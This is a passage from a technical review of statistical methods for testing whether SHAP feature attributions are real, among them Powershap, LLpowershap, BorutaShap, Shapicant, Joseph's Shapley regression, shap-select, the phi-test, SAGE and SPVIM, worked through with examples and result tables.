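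XAItest, a package by Fievet and Hergalant, instead adds a feature that is only just significant when tested alone against the outcome, with a chosen p-value that defaults to 0.049. The user trains a model and looks for features with higher importance than the added one. Bioconductor's *XAItest* guide uses a decision tree and impurity importance, but the idea also works with SHAP. In the four-feature example, the added feature would have a mean absolute SHAP of about 0.50, so only A would pass. This method needs just one extra round of training, but it provides a threshold rather than a p-value, and its null hypothesis is unclear.

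### Using the loss and several kinds of noise

*LLpowershap* changes Powershap in three ways. It divides the model's loss, instead of its prediction, among the features, using held-out rows. In each round, it adds five random features with differently shaped distributions and keeps the highest of their scores. It then uses the Mann–Whitney (rank-sum) test to compare a feature's scores over all rounds with these highest noise scores. The null hypothesis is that the two sets of scores have the same distribution. *LLpowershap* starts with 20 rounds.

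SHAP values of the loss can reveal overfitting that ordinary SHAP values don't show. Suppose a patient in the training data has the wrong diagnosis on record, and the model has used a noise feature to fit it. An identical patient in the held-out data, with the correct diagnosis, gets the same prediction and the same ordinary SHAP values. The SHAP values of the loss differ, however, because the feature lowers the loss for the first patient and raises it for the second. The other methods don't ignore overfitting, though, since the model can also overfit the artificial noise, which raises the score that real features have to exceed.

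Adding several noise features turned out to be necessary. With only one, the loss-based method selected up to 15 noise features in some simulations.

### Results and running times

*LLpowershap* compares the four methods on simulated data with a yes-or-no outcome and on health records from UK Biobank. The first two columns of numbers in the table are from simulations with 500 features and 5,000 rows. The first covers datasets with 250 informative features, and the second averages results over 25 datasets with between 50 and 485 noise features. The last column gives the time taken on the health records of 344,376 people, with 2,828 features.

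| Method | Informative features found, out of 250 | Noise features selected | Hours on UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLpowershap | 201 | 0.88 | 3.6 |
| Powershap | 214 | 3.92 | 1.2 |
| BorutaShap | 66 | 0.04 | 9.7 |
| Shapicant | 85 | 1.04 | 29.5 |

BorutaShap selects almost no noise, but it misses many informative features because each one must score higher than the best of hundreds of shadow features. With 10,000 rows, Powershap and LLpowershap found nearly all 250 informative features, while BorutaShap found 140 and Shapicant 137.

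Shapicant did badly on a seemingly easier task with 20 features and 10,000 rows, where it selected 5.84 noise features on average, nearly half of the 12.6 available. The null hypothesis may explain this, because shuffling all the outcomes tests whether any feature matters rather than whether a particular feature does. A model trained on shuffled outcomes has little to learn, so its predictions should stay fairly close to the average. A model trained on real outcomes can make much more extreme predictions, so any noise feature it uses may get larger SHAP values.

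Verhaeghe and colleagues used a different tree-based model in their own tests. On Madelon, which has only 20 relevant features, Powershap selected 22 features in 132 seconds, BorutaShap 10 in 186 and Shapicant 30 in 632. Powershap therefore included at least two noise features and Shapicant at least ten. On all five real or benchmark datasets, models using Powershap's selection predicted about as well as the best alternative.

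Among the seven methods in the later comparison, LLpowershap had the best average rank for predictive performance, 2.19. An F-test, which checks each feature separately for a linear relation with the outcome, came second with 2.50, and the difference was not significant. But the F-test kept far more features. On the UK Biobank data, for example, it kept 589, while LLpowershap kept 41.

All these methods require repeated training, and Kim and colleagues give this as a reason for using only the SHAP values of an existing model. (The method shap-select also avoids most of the cost, by regressing the outcome on the SHAP values of one trained model.)

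### More rounds are not more data

BorutaShap, Powershap and LLpowershap calculate p-values from repeated rounds, but every round uses the same outcomes. If a noise feature happens to match the outcomes in this dataset, it will still match them after the analyst draws new artificial noise, so it can score well in round after round, and its p-value will keep shrinking.

If every real feature is independent noise and BorutaShap runs for an unlimited number of rounds, the chance of a false positive is about 50%, however strict the cut-off. The highest-scoring real feature is as likely as not to score above the best shadow's median score. If it does, it will beat the best shadow in more than half the rounds, and the software will eventually confirm it. BorutaShap did much better in the simulations, selecting at most 0.16 noise features per dataset on average, but those datasets all contained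 informative features and the software stopped after a limited number of rounds.

Powershap draws new training rows each time, which helps, but any two training sets still share most of their rows. By a rough calculation, a noise feature in the four-feature setting has about a one-in-ten chance of passing ten rounds, even though the cut-off is 0.01. However, in the simulations with tree-based models and thousands of rows, Powershap selected only about 1% to 3% of the noise features.

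LLpowershap can produce p-values below one in ten million after 20 rounds if every one of a feature's scores is higher than every noise score. That is strong evidence about what would happen in another round on the same data, but much weaker evidence about a new sample of patients. Outcome shuffling avoids this problem because each shuffle creates new chance matches between the features and the outcomes, including for real features that are only noise.

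### When artificial noise is a poor match

A shuffled copy loses its correlation with the other features as well as with the outcome. If a feature has no effect of its own but correlates with one that does, the model may use it as a stand-in. The model can't use the shuffled copy this way, so the real feature gets a higher score. Shuffling the outcomes instead leaves the relations between features unchanged, according to Shapicant's documentation. This solves only part of the problem, because the feature still gets credit as a stand-in only in the model trained on the real outcomes. The simulations didn't test this because they contained no redundant features.

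Random features can also be a poor benchmark when their values are of a different kind from the real feature's. Tree-based models tend to give higher scores to noise features with many distinct values, so continuous noise sets too high a bar for a yes-or-no feature. The five random features in LLpowershap have different distributions, but all are continuous. BorutaShap's shadows keep the original features' values, but its threshold is the highest score of any shadow, which will often belong to a continuous one. The documentation of arfs, another package based on Boruta, describes this maximum as often too strict. The package lets users choose a lower percentile, which allows more false positives. Shapicant avoids the problem by comparing each feature only with itself under shuffled outcomes.

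The mismatch can also occur in linear models. For example, if a flag is "yes" for 1% of rows and is pure noise, its mean absolute SHAP value is on average less than a quarter of the random feature's in Powershap. The flag's slope has to be about 3.5 standard errors from zero for its mean absolute SHAP value to exceed the random feature's average. If the slope were 3 standard errors from zero, an ordinary regression would give a p-value of about 0.003, but Powershap would probably discard the flag.

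Adding features changes the model being explained. Kursa and Rudnicki acknowledge that importance scores are sensitive to unimportant features, including the shadows. In their Madelon run, the scores of the relevant features rose as the software removed noise. Claborne and colleagues found that added noise changed the ranking of real features in neural networks. To limit this effect, Boruta reshuffles the shadows and drops rejected features as it runs. Powershap adds only one feature because duplicating every feature can make a neural network much larger and slower to train. Shapicant adds none, but it trains its comparison models on shuffled outcomes, so they may resemble the original model even less.

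## Regressing the outcome on the SHAP values

Even if a noise feature has a large mean absolute SHAP value, its SHAP values should not correlate with the outcome on new rows. Some researchers therefore count an attribution as real only if it correlates with held-out outcomes. Checking this takes one trained model and one regression, which is much less computation than retraining the model many times to compare the features' SHAP values with those of artificial noise.

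### The Shapley regression

Joseph, an economist at the Bank of England, proposed the test in 2019 and published a revised version in December 2024. It has four steps:

1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Compute the SHAP values of every feature for the held-out rows.
3. Regress the held-out outcomes on all the SHAP values together.
4. Test each feature's coefficient.

The regression in step 3 is

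yᵢ = b₀ + b₁φ₁(xᵢ) + … + b_d φ_d(xᵢ) + errorᵢ

where yᵢ is the outcome of held-out row i and φⱼ(xᵢ) is the SHAP value of feature j for that row. If the model were perfect, the SHAP values and the baseline would add up to the expected outcome in every row, so every coefficient would be 1.

The null hypothesis for feature j is bⱼ ≤ 0. The test is one-sided because the SHAP values already contain the direction of the feature's effect on the prediction. An ordinary regression usually tests whether a slope differs from zero in either direction, because a feature can raise or lower the outcome. In the bicycle model, for example, humidity has negative SHAP values on humid days. If people actually rent fewer bicycles on those days, negative SHAP values go with low rentals, and the coefficient is positive.

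A negative coefficient would mean that rentals tended to be higher on days when the model lowered its prediction because of humidity. This gives no support to what the model learned about humidity, though humidity may still matter, since the model may have learned a real effect backwards. *Parametric inference with universal function approximators* (2019), Joseph's earlier version of the paper, describes negative coefficients as a sign of poor learning and adds that they are usually not significant even in a two-sided test.

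Joseph proves that with unlimited data, the true coefficient is 1 for a feature that is part of the real relation and 0 for noise. With limited data, the coefficient indicates how far learning has progressed. The model overstates a feature's effect when the coefficient is below 1 and understates it when the coefficient is above 1.

### The linear case

For a linear model we can work out the coefficient exactly. Suppose the features are independent, the true slope of feature j is θⱼ and the fitted slope is βⱼ. The SHAP value is βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), so the feature's real contribution to the outcome, measured from its mean, is

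θⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ) = (θⱼ/βⱼ) × φⱼ

The regression looks for the number that turns SHAP values into real contributions, so

bⱼ = θⱼ / βⱼ

The coefficient is the true slope divided by the fitted slope. In the four-feature example, this gives 1.0/0.9 = 1.11 for A, 0 for the noise feature B, 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for C and 0.2/0.2 = 1 for D.

Joseph states that regressing the outcome on a linear model's SHAP values always gives coefficients of 1. This is true on the rows used to fit the model, where the regression finds the same slopes again. On held-out rows, the algebra in Joseph's proof instead gives the ratio of the slope fitted on those rows to the model's slope.

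The difference shows why the test needs held-out rows. On the training rows, even B would get a coefficient of 1. The problem is worse with flexible models. If a model has memorised every training outcome, its SHAP values and the baseline add up to those outcomes exactly, so the regression fits perfectly and every feature the model uses gets a p-value of zero.

With 1,000 held-out rows, the standard error of bⱼ in this example is 2/(√1000 × |βⱼ|), since the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The table gives the p-value for an estimate equal to its expected value.

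| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Coefficient | Standard error | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 1.11 | 0.07 | <0.001 |
| B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.057 |
| D | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.32 | <0.001 |

D has the shortest SHAP bar but passes the test easily, while C and B fail. The p-values rank the features correctly because the size of the fitted slope cancels. A steeper fitted slope shrinks the regression coefficient and its standard error by the same factor, so the size of the test statistic depends only on the true slope, the noise and the number of rows. Training affects only the sign of the statistic, through the sign of the fitted slope, which the test checks on the held-out rows.

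### Aligned features that make predictions worse

C narrowly fails the test. With 10,000 held-out rows it would pass, because its coefficient would be five standard errors above zero. But the mean-replacement calculation showed that C makes this model's predictions worse, and more test rows wouldn't change that.

The coefficient itself reveals the problem. Suppose we take a feature out of the model by subtracting its SHAP value from every prediction. If the SHAP values of different features are uncorrelated and average zero, the mean squared error changes by

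(average of φⱼ²) × (2bⱼ − 1)

The first factor is never negative, so the sign depends on whether bⱼ is above or below 0.5. Removing the feature makes predictions worse if bⱼ is above 0.5 and improves them if it is below. For C, the formula gives 0.16 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.08, the same value as before. The derivation requires only that the SHAP values be uncorrelated, not that the model be linear.

A coefficient between 0 and 0.5 therefore means that the feature's modelled effect has the right sign but is so large that it makes predictions worse. Shrinking the effect can be better than deleting the feature, as it is for C, where multiplying the SHAP values by 0.25 would bring the slope from 0.4 down to the true 0.1.

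An analyst who wants to know whether a feature improves this model's predictions should therefore test against 0.5 instead of 0. Detecting a coefficient of 1 with the same confidence then takes four times as many rows. With 1,000 rows, for example, D's coefficient is 3.2 standard errors above 0 but only 1.6 above 0.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.057.

### What the test assumes

Joseph's theory requires the rows to be independent and the table to include every feature in the true relation, though it can also include noise features. The model must be flexible enough to learn that relation given enough data, and the regression must use rows that the model was not trained on.

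The model's error also has to shrink fast enough as the training set grows. If the error shrinks in proportion to m^(−ξ), where m is the number of training rows, Joseph's earlier version allows at most m^(2ξ) held-out rows. When ξ is 1/2, the held-out set can be as large as the training set. When ξ is 1/4, a model trained on 10,000 rows can have only 100 held-out rows, because with more, the regression would be precise enough for the model's remaining errors to matter.

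Joseph's remedy is to split the data into many parts, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each part. For 10,000 rows and ξ = 1/4, the formula requires at least 101 parts, and so as many trained models. The earlier version takes the median result over the parts and treats a 95% interval as a 90% one to allow for the splitting. It lists the method's two main drawbacks as the large number of parts and the difficulty of computing Shapley values for many features.

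These speed requirements seem unnecessary for the more modest conclusion that a model's attributions are associated with the outcome. Once a model is trained, its SHAP values on fresh rows are just numbers, and regressing outcomes on them is an ordinary regression. With enough independent rows and robust standard errors, the p-value is valid for that model, however slowly the model learns. The assumptions about learning matter for the further conclusion that the feature is part of the true relation.

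### A simulation with interactions

Joseph tested the method on an outcome with a known formula:

outcome = t + t·z₁ + z₁·z₂ + noise

Here t is a treatment that half the cases receive at random, and z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal features. The treatment raises the outcome by 1 on average, but by more when z₁ is high.

Ordinary SHAP values would mix the terms of this formula, because they split every interaction between the features involved. Joseph therefore uses the Shapley–Taylor decomposition, which gives interactions their own components. For the older smoker in the heart-attack example, it gives 5 points to smoking, 1 to age and 4 to their interaction.

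With three features, the decomposition has seven components besides the intercept: three for single features, three for pairs and one for all three together. Only the treatment itself, t·z₁ and z₁·z₂ affect the outcome. Joseph trained random forests, support vector machines (models that fit smooth curves to data) and neural networks on samples of different sizes, then regressed the outcome on the components.

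The coefficients of the three real components converged to 1 for all three kinds of model, and the 99% confidence intervals of the spurious components always included zero. The method needed between a few hundred and a thousand rows, depending on the model, to distinguish real from spurious components. The random forest still did not fit the shape of the t·z₁ effect well at 1,000 rows, while the support vector machine fit it nearly correctly at 100.

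The coefficients of the spurious components did not converge to 0, although Joseph's theorem gives that as the limit. The components' share of the predictions did shrink towards zero. The linear case explains why the coefficients did not. A noise feature's estimated coefficient is its slope on the held-out rows divided by its slope on the training rows, and because its true slope is zero, both of these are due to chance. Both get smaller as the data grow, but their ratio doesn't. With m training rows and n held-out rows, the absolute value of a noise feature's coefficient is larger than √(m/n) half the time.

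With the common split of 80% for training and 20% for testing, √(m/n) is 2, so half of noise features would have coefficients above 2 or below −2, however large the dataset. About 13% would have coefficients between 0.5 and 1.5 and look well learned. The p-value isn't affected, because the standard error is just as large. A coefficient close to 1 suggests that the model learned the feature well only if its standard error is small.

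### An experiment with Bank of England texts

Joseph also applied the method to a randomised experiment on more than a thousand people. Some read a plain text summary of a Bank of England policy announcement, and the others read a "relatable summary" with pictures and everyday examples such as grocery shopping. On the same comprehension test, scored from 0 to 7, the plain text readers averaged 2.53 and the relatable summary readers averaged 3.80.

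Seven models estimated how much the relatable summary helped each person, given age, income, gender and other characteristics. Three were the kinds used in the simulation, one was a causal forest (a random forest adapted to estimating treatment effects), and three were "X-learners", which combine separate models for treated and untreated people. The seven models' estimates of the average benefit ranged from 1.19 to 1.40 points.

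Joseph then regressed people's scores on the estimated benefit, first for everyone and again for only those who had read the relatable summary. Another regression used only the part of the benefit that the model attributed to the combination of the summary and the reader's age. The table gives the coefficients, with one-sided p-values in brackets for the treated group.

| Model | Everyone | Treated only | Treated only, age part |
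|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.33 (0.15) | 0.92 (0.12) |
| Support vector machine | 1.02 | 0.99 (0.04) | 5.01 (<0.01) |
| Neural network | 0.91 | 0.30 (0.31) | 3.00 (0.15) |
| Causal forest | 1.01 | 0.24 (0.37) | 0.21 (0.47) |
| X-learner, random forest | 0.95 | 0.70 (0.02) | 1.65 (0.03) |
| X-learner, support vector machine | 0.97 | 1.52 (<0.01) | 2.79 (<0.01) |
| X-learner, neural network | 0.84 | 0.39 (0.06) | 2.00 (0.10) |

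In the first column, every coefficient is close to 1 and every p-value is below 0.01. This test is easy to pass, because a model that predicted the same benefit of 1.3 points for every treated reader would pass it too. The second column tests whether the model can predict which readers benefit more. Only three of the seven models have a p-value below 0.05, and if we corrected for seven tests, only the X-learner with support vector machines would remain significant.

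For the causal forest, a test of the model's output and a test of alignment gave different results. Joseph compared the age part of the estimated benefit between the oldest and youngest fifths of readers, and the difference was highly significant for all seven models. But the causal forest's age part had a coefficient of 0.21 and a p-value of 0.47. So the model's estimates differ between old and young readers, but there is little evidence in the readers' scores that the benefit does.

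The two models based on support vector machines do show alignment for age. Both estimate that the summary helps older people more, up to an age of about 60 to 70. Joseph trusts the shape of these curves but advises caution about their values, because the coefficients are far above 1.

Those large coefficients may simply reflect older readers scoring higher on any text. Everyone in the treated group read the same text, so a regression within that group can't distinguish this from the summary helping older readers more. Joseph cites a review in which knowledge of monetary policy mostly increases with age. If that is also true of these readers, the age part would correlate with their scores even if the summary helped everyone equally. The second column of the table has the same weakness. A regression that included the untreated readers and controlled for age separately would be more convincing.

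### The training bootstrap

The Shapley regression takes the trained model as given. To find out how much the SHAP values themselves depend on the training data, Joseph uses a training bootstrap:

1. Hold out one part of the data.
2. Draw rows at random, with replacement, from the rest and train a new model on them.
3. Compute SHAP values for the held-out rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then hold out the next part and start again.

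The spread of a SHAP value over the repetitions gives its confidence interval. In the four-feature example, with 50 training rows, the fitted slope of B would vary by about 0.3 from one bootstrap sample to the next. For a row where B is one standard deviation above its mean, the SHAP value is 0.3, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.9. The interval includes zero, so the analyst would have reason to doubt B before looking at any held-out outcome.

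The random division into parts adds some variation. Joseph estimates this variation by repeating the division, then widens the interval at both ends by that amount. In the text experiment, the interval for the random forest's average benefit barely changed, from 1.18–1.37 to 1.17–1.38. The neural network's interval grew more, from 1.04–1.35 to 0.90–1.43.

A narrow bootstrap interval means only that retraining gives similar answers. If a model smooths too heavily, it will flatten a real effect every time, and the interval will be narrow around the wrong value. Joseph notes that the average over repetitions can be biased in finite samples and offers the Shapley regression as a check for this bias, because a flattened effect produces a coefficient above 1.

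### Reporting size and significance together

The coefficient of a Shapley regression is a poor measure of importance. It is better described as the factor by which the analyst should multiply the model's attributions. In the four-feature example, A and D have similar coefficients, 1.11 and 1.00, although A's true effect is five times as large as D's. *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (2025), which applies the method to inflation, instead describes the coefficient as the strength of the relationship between the Shapley value and the outcome.

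Joseph's earlier version proposes the Shapley share coefficient for reporting results. It has three parts:

- The size is the feature's share of all attributions. For each row, the analyst divides the absolute SHAP value of the feature by the sum of the absolute SHAP values of all features, then averages over rows.
- The sign is that of the feature's slope in an ordinary linear regression.
- Stars indicate the significance level in the Shapley regression.

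In the four-feature example, we can approximate each feature's share of the model's attributions by dividing its mean absolute SHAP value by the total. With 1,000 held-out rows, the entries would be about +0.50*** for A, +0.22 for C, +0.17 for B and +0.11*** for D. D has three stars despite having a smaller share than the noise feature B, which has none. A bar chart of the shares wouldn't show this difference in significance.

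The sign is the weakest part of the result. If both low and high values of a feature raise the outcome, a linear regression may give that feature a positive, negative or near-zero slope, so the sign would mean very little.

*An interpretable machine learning workflow with an application to economic forecasting* (Buckmann and Joseph, 2022) sets out three steps for institutions such as central banks: comparing the accuracy of machine-learning models with that of simpler ones, measuring the importance of each variable, and running a Shapley regression. Buckmann and Joseph demonstrate the steps by forecasting changes in US unemployment a year ahead, where neural networks and boosted trees did better than linear models. Economic data of this kind fit poorly with the assumption that rows are independent, because one month resembles the next. The earlier version of Joseph's paper suggests handling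 this in the regression by using standard errors that allow for dependence over time.

Buckmann and Joseph describe the third step as finding out which variables make a statistically significant contribution to the model's accuracy. The usual test against zero doesn't quite establish this, because with 10,000 rows C would pass it while making the model less accurate. A claim about accuracy needs the test against 0.5.

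### Selecting features with shap-select

*shap-select*, by Kraev, Koseoglu and colleagues at the payments company Wise (2024), uses the same regression to choose features. It regresses the outcome on SHAP values computed on validation rows, using logistic regression if the outcome is a category. It keeps only features with a positive coefficient and a p-value below 0.05.

The shap-select paper explains the rule in terms of prediction error. Setting a coefficient to zero removes the feature, and if the best coefficient is negative, zero is closer to it than 1 is. This is correct, but the same argument applies to every coefficient below 0.5, and shap-select keeps a feature like C if there are enough rows. Keeping C may do little harm in practice, because the analyst retrains the model on the selected features and C gets a new slope. That slope could be better or worse than the old one.

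For outcomes with several categories, the software runs one regression per category and takes each feature's best result. It then applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of categories, but not for the number of features. The p-values are two-sided and the coefficient must be positive, so about 2.5% of noise features pass a single test. With 100 noise features, an analyst should expect two or three to pass.

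Kraev and colleagues tested the method on 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. They used 60% of the data for training, 20% for selecting features and 20% for the final test. The F1 score in the table combines the share of frauds the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The last column is calculated from the accuracies they report and the size of the test set.

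| Method | Features kept | F1 score | Seconds | Errors in about 57,000 test transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shap-select | 6 | 0.870 | 22 | 23 |
| Top 15 by SHAP magnitude | 15 | 0.869 | 7 | 23 |
| Boruta | 11 | 0.881 | 96 | 21 |
| Recursive feature elimination | 15 | 0.857 | 13 | 25 |
| HISEL | 30 | 0.859 | 109 | 25 |
| No selection | 30 | 0.859 | 2 | 25 |

(Recursive feature elimination repeatedly drops the weakest feature and retrains. HISEL looks for features that share much information with the outcome and little with each other.)

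The paper says at one point that shap-select performed best on the test set, but Boruta scores higher in the paper's own results. The methods differ by at most four errors on a test set with about 100 frauds, so this dataset can't show which method is better. Ranking by SHAP magnitude led to as many errors as testing for alignment. The clearest advantage of shap-select is that it reached similar accuracy with only six features.

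Kraev and colleagues also ran the procedure again on the selected features. Whenever the second round removed more features, the model got worse. One possible reason is low power, since the selection rows also contain only about 100 frauds.

An example in the documentation of *shap-select* shows how erratic the coefficients of weak features can be. The five strongest features have coefficients between 0.92 and 1.10. The three weakest have 2.87, 1.93 and −4.54, but none of these is significant. Dividing each coefficient by its t-value gives standard errors of about 3 for the three weakest features, compared with 0.05 for the two strongest, so the 2.87 is not evidence that the model understates that feature's effect threefold. Very small SHAP values would produce this pattern, because they need a large coefficient to make any difference to the outcome.

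### When SHAP values overlap

Kraev and colleagues warn that if two identical features both predict the outcome well, the regression can't separate their effects, and neither is significant. A simple significance filter would then discard both.

Less extreme overlap reduces power in the same way. If a feature's SHAP values have a correlation of 0.9 with those of one other feature, the standard error of its coefficient grows by a factor of about 2.3. In the four-feature example with 1,000 rows, this would reduce D's t-value from 3.2 to 1.4, and D would no longer pass the significance test.

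To avoid losing both features, shap-select removes only the feature with the lowest t-value, repeats the regression on the remaining SHAP values, and continues until no features are left. Once one of two duplicates is removed, the other can explain what they previously explained together and become significant. The regressions also include a tiny penalty on large coefficients, which helps when two sets of SHAP values are almost identical. However, the p-values no longer have their usual meaning, because the software chooses which features to remove by looking at the same outcomes that it then uses to test the others.

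Another option is to treat related features as one. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) study 845 patients with colorectal cancer, using data that include the activity of many genes. They compute one Shapley value per patient for all the genes together and use these values to test whether the genes as a group matter for relapse-free survival. This avoids having to separate the effects of genes whose activity rises and falls together, but it can't show whether any single gene matters.

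### One coefficient for a curved effect

The regression can handle curved effects because it uses SHAP values instead of the features themselves. If the outcome is high at both extremes of a feature and the model has learned this, the SHAP values are also high at both extremes, so their relationship with the outcome is linear.

The overall coefficient can mislead when the model has learned the wrong curve. Suppose a standard normal feature raises the outcome one for one above zero and has no effect below zero, but the model has learned a slope of 1 everywhere. The coefficient is 1 in the upper half of the data, where the model's slope is right, and 0 in the lower half. Over all rows it is 0.5, the value at which a feature neither helps nor harms predictions. That is accurate on average, even though the feature improves predictions for half the rows and worsens them by the same amount for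 the other half.

A feature can fail the test even when both the model and the outcome depend on it. For example, if the outcome is high at both extremes of the feature but the model has learned a straight line, the errors on the two sides cancel and the coefficient is zero.

Joseph states that the results apply only to the region of the data tested. A coefficient of 1 over the whole dataset suggests that the model is right about typical cases, but showing that the attributions are unbiased everywhere would require a coefficient of 1 in every part of the data. Testing the parts separately leaves fewer rows for each test and produces more p-values to correct for, so in practice analysts can check only a few divisions, such as older and younger readers.

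### The phi-test

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ϕ-test*, also combine SHAP values with a regression, but they leave the outcome out of it. Their procedure has three stages:

1. Rank the features by mean absolute SHAP and keep the top M, where the analyst chooses M.
2. Regress the model's predictions on the values of these features, using a method that keeps only some of them.
3. Compute a p-value and a confidence interval for each remaining feature, with a correction for the selection in stage 2.

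The correction in stage 3, called selective inference, compares each result only with others that would have passed the same selection, as Goldwasser and Hooker's test of the top rank does. Suppose a method reports a coefficient only if it is more than 2 standard errors from zero, and one coefficient is 2.5 standard errors away. Its ordinary two-sided p-value is 0.012. But about 27% of noise features that pass the filter reach 2.5 or more, so the corrected p-value is 0.27.

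Kim, Choi and colleagues do not correct for stage 1, arguing that the SHAP ranking is fixed before the regression begins and so can't bias it. This argument is doubtful because the ranking and the regression both come from the same model's predictions. In their experiments, they avoid the issue by selecting features on one half of the training data and fitting the final regression on the other half.

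A bigger difficulty is that the theory behind the p-values treats the predictions as a linear function of the features plus random noise, but a trained model always gives the same prediction for the same row. The "noise" is therefore the part of the model that a linear function can't describe. In the four-feature example, the model is linear, so nothing is left over, and the regression would recover B's slope of 0.3 exactly, with a confidence interval of zero width.

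A later version of the paper, retitled *ϕ-Table*, makes more modest claims. It presents the regression as a linear summary of the model and reports how much of the variation in the predictions the summary captures. The summary captured 98% of the variation for a random forest trained on power-plant data, and all the top features had a clear direction. For bicycle rentals it captured only 40%, and the confidence intervals of about a third of the top features included zero.

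In a simulation with known effects, more than half of the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP had no clear direction. Some affected the outcome symmetrically, and others mattered only in combination with other features. Such features can have long bars in a SHAP chart but coefficients near zero in a regression on the raw feature values. The Shapley regression would keep the ones whose SHAP values are associated with the outcome.

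## Measuring a feature's effect on prediction error instead

With enough held-out rows, feature C in the four-feature model is statistically significant in a Shapley regression even though it makes predictions worse. Some researchers avoid this problem by crediting each feature with the accuracy it adds instead of its share of the output. An overfitted noise feature then scores zero or less, no matter how much it changes the predictions.

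### Error contribution

The data scientist Samuele Mazzanti proposed a simple version in 2023, in KDnuggets' *Your Features Are Important?*. The analyst subtracts a feature's SHAP value from each prediction and checks whether the errors grow or shrink. The feature's error contribution is the average over held-out rows of

|y − ŷ| − |y − (ŷ − φⱼ)|

where y is the outcome, ŷ is the prediction and φⱼ is the SHAP value. A negative result means that the feature reduces the error.

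Suppose a made-up model predicts daily bicycle rentals from the temperature and the phase of the moon, and its average prediction is 100.

| Day | Rentals | SHAP, temperature | SHAP, moon | Prediction | Error | Error without temperature | Error without moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | +20 | −15 | 105 | 25 | 45 | 10 |
| 2 | 70 | −10 | −20 | 70 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 80 | −15 | +25 | 110 | 30 | 45 | 5 |

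The average error is 18.3 with both features, 33.3 without temperature and 11.7 without the moon. Temperature therefore contributes −15 to the error, and the moon contributes +6.7. A SHAP bar chart would rank the moon first, because its mean absolute SHAP value is 20 and temperature's is 15.

This quick check has no null hypothesis or p-value, so it isn't a statistical test. The moon's +6.7 is the average of +15, −20 and +25, which has a standard error of about 14, so three days are too few to show whether the moon makes predictions worse. With many independent held-out rows, an analyst could apply a t-test to these differences.

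Subtracting a SHAP value is also not the same as removing the feature. The heart-attack model predicts 16% for the older smoker, and subtracting the 7 points for smoking leaves 9%. But given only the person's age, the model predicts 7%. The gap arises because the SHAP value for age still includes its share of the extra risk from being both older and a smoker. In a linear model there is no gap, and subtracting a SHAP value is the same as replacing the feature with its mean.

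In the KDnuggets article, Mazzanti tests the idea on gold returns, using 120 features. On the training rows, features with larger SHAP values reduced the error more. On the validation rows, some features with sizeable SHAP values increased it. Mazzanti then removed features one at a time. Removing the most harmful features first led to a test error of 1.94, compared with 2.04 for removing those with the smallest SHAP values first. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one random split of a time series. The outcome is the return over the next 22 days, which is similar for neighbouring days, so many test rows probably have a near-copy among the training rows.

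### Masking features or refitting the model

Removing one feature at a time undervalues features that can substitute for each other, because accuracy drops little when only one of them is removed. The Shapley formula addresses this by averaging a feature's contribution over all sets of other features. We can use it to divide accuracy, rather than a prediction, among the features by choosing a value function v(S) that measures how accurate predictions are when only the features in S are known.

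Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, keep one trained model and mask the features outside S. Their method is called SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), and its value function is

v(S) = average loss of the mean prediction − average loss of f_S

where f_S is the model's average prediction when only the features in S are known.

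Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, refit the model for each set. Their measure is called SPVIM (Shapley population variable importance measure), and its value function is

v(S) = the best score that any model using only the features in S could achieve

where the score could be R-squared, for example. Training a new model on the features in S gives an estimate of this.

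The four-feature example shows the difference. The table gives both measures as percentages of the outcome's variance.

| Feature | True slope | Fitted slope | SAGE | SPVIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | −1.8 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.6 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 17.0 | 20.8 |

C has a negative SAGE value because this model's slope for C is far too steep. Its SPVIM is positive because a better model could use C to improve predictions. A researcher needs the SAGE value to decide whether to trust this model, and the SPVIM to decide whether to collect C in the next study. Covert and colleagues show that the two value functions agree if the model is already the best possible and the loss is squared error or cross-entropy (the usual loss for predicted probabilities).

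### Calculating SAGE

SAGE values are the averages of SHAP values of the loss, which *LLpowershap* compares with those of noise features. Covert and colleagues calculate them more directly:

1. Pick a random row and a random order of the features.
2. Reveal the row's features one at a time in that order. At each step, fill in the hidden features with values from other rows and average the model's predictions.
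3. Credit each feature with the drop in loss when it is revealed.
4. Repeat many times and average the credits.

This took 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than explaining every row separately. The method also produces confidence intervals, but like Goldwasser and Hooker's rank tests, they account only for the error from random sampling in these steps.

Covert and colleagues retrained models on thousands of random subsets of features and checked whether subsets with a higher total SAGE value predicted better. The correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99 on three datasets about bank customers and bicycle rentals, 0.86 on breast cancer data and 0.49 on images of digits. Permutation importance came within 0.01 of SAGE on all five. Scoring each feature by retraining the model without it gave a correlation of only 0.26 on credit data and −0.45 on the digits. The experiment didn't include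 mean absolute SHAP, so it doesn't show how much better SAGE is than a SHAP ranking.

SAGE can also reveal faulty data. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in some test data for a bank marketing model, the month feature's SAGE value fell well below its value on correct data.

A high SAGE value doesn't always mean an analyst should keep the feature. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples in which Shapley scores are a poor guide to choosing a subset of features. For instance, two identical features share the credit equally, but a model needs only one of them.

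### Estimating and testing SPVIM

An exact SPVIM calculation with 37 features would need about 137 billion models, one for each subset. Williamson and Feng use a sample instead:

1. Draw random subsets of features, using the Shapley weights. The number of draws is proportional to the number of rows.
2. Train a model on each distinct subset and score it on held-out rows.
3. Find one number per feature so that the sum over the features in a subset is as close as possible to that subset's gain in score. The numbers for all the features must add up to the full model's gain.

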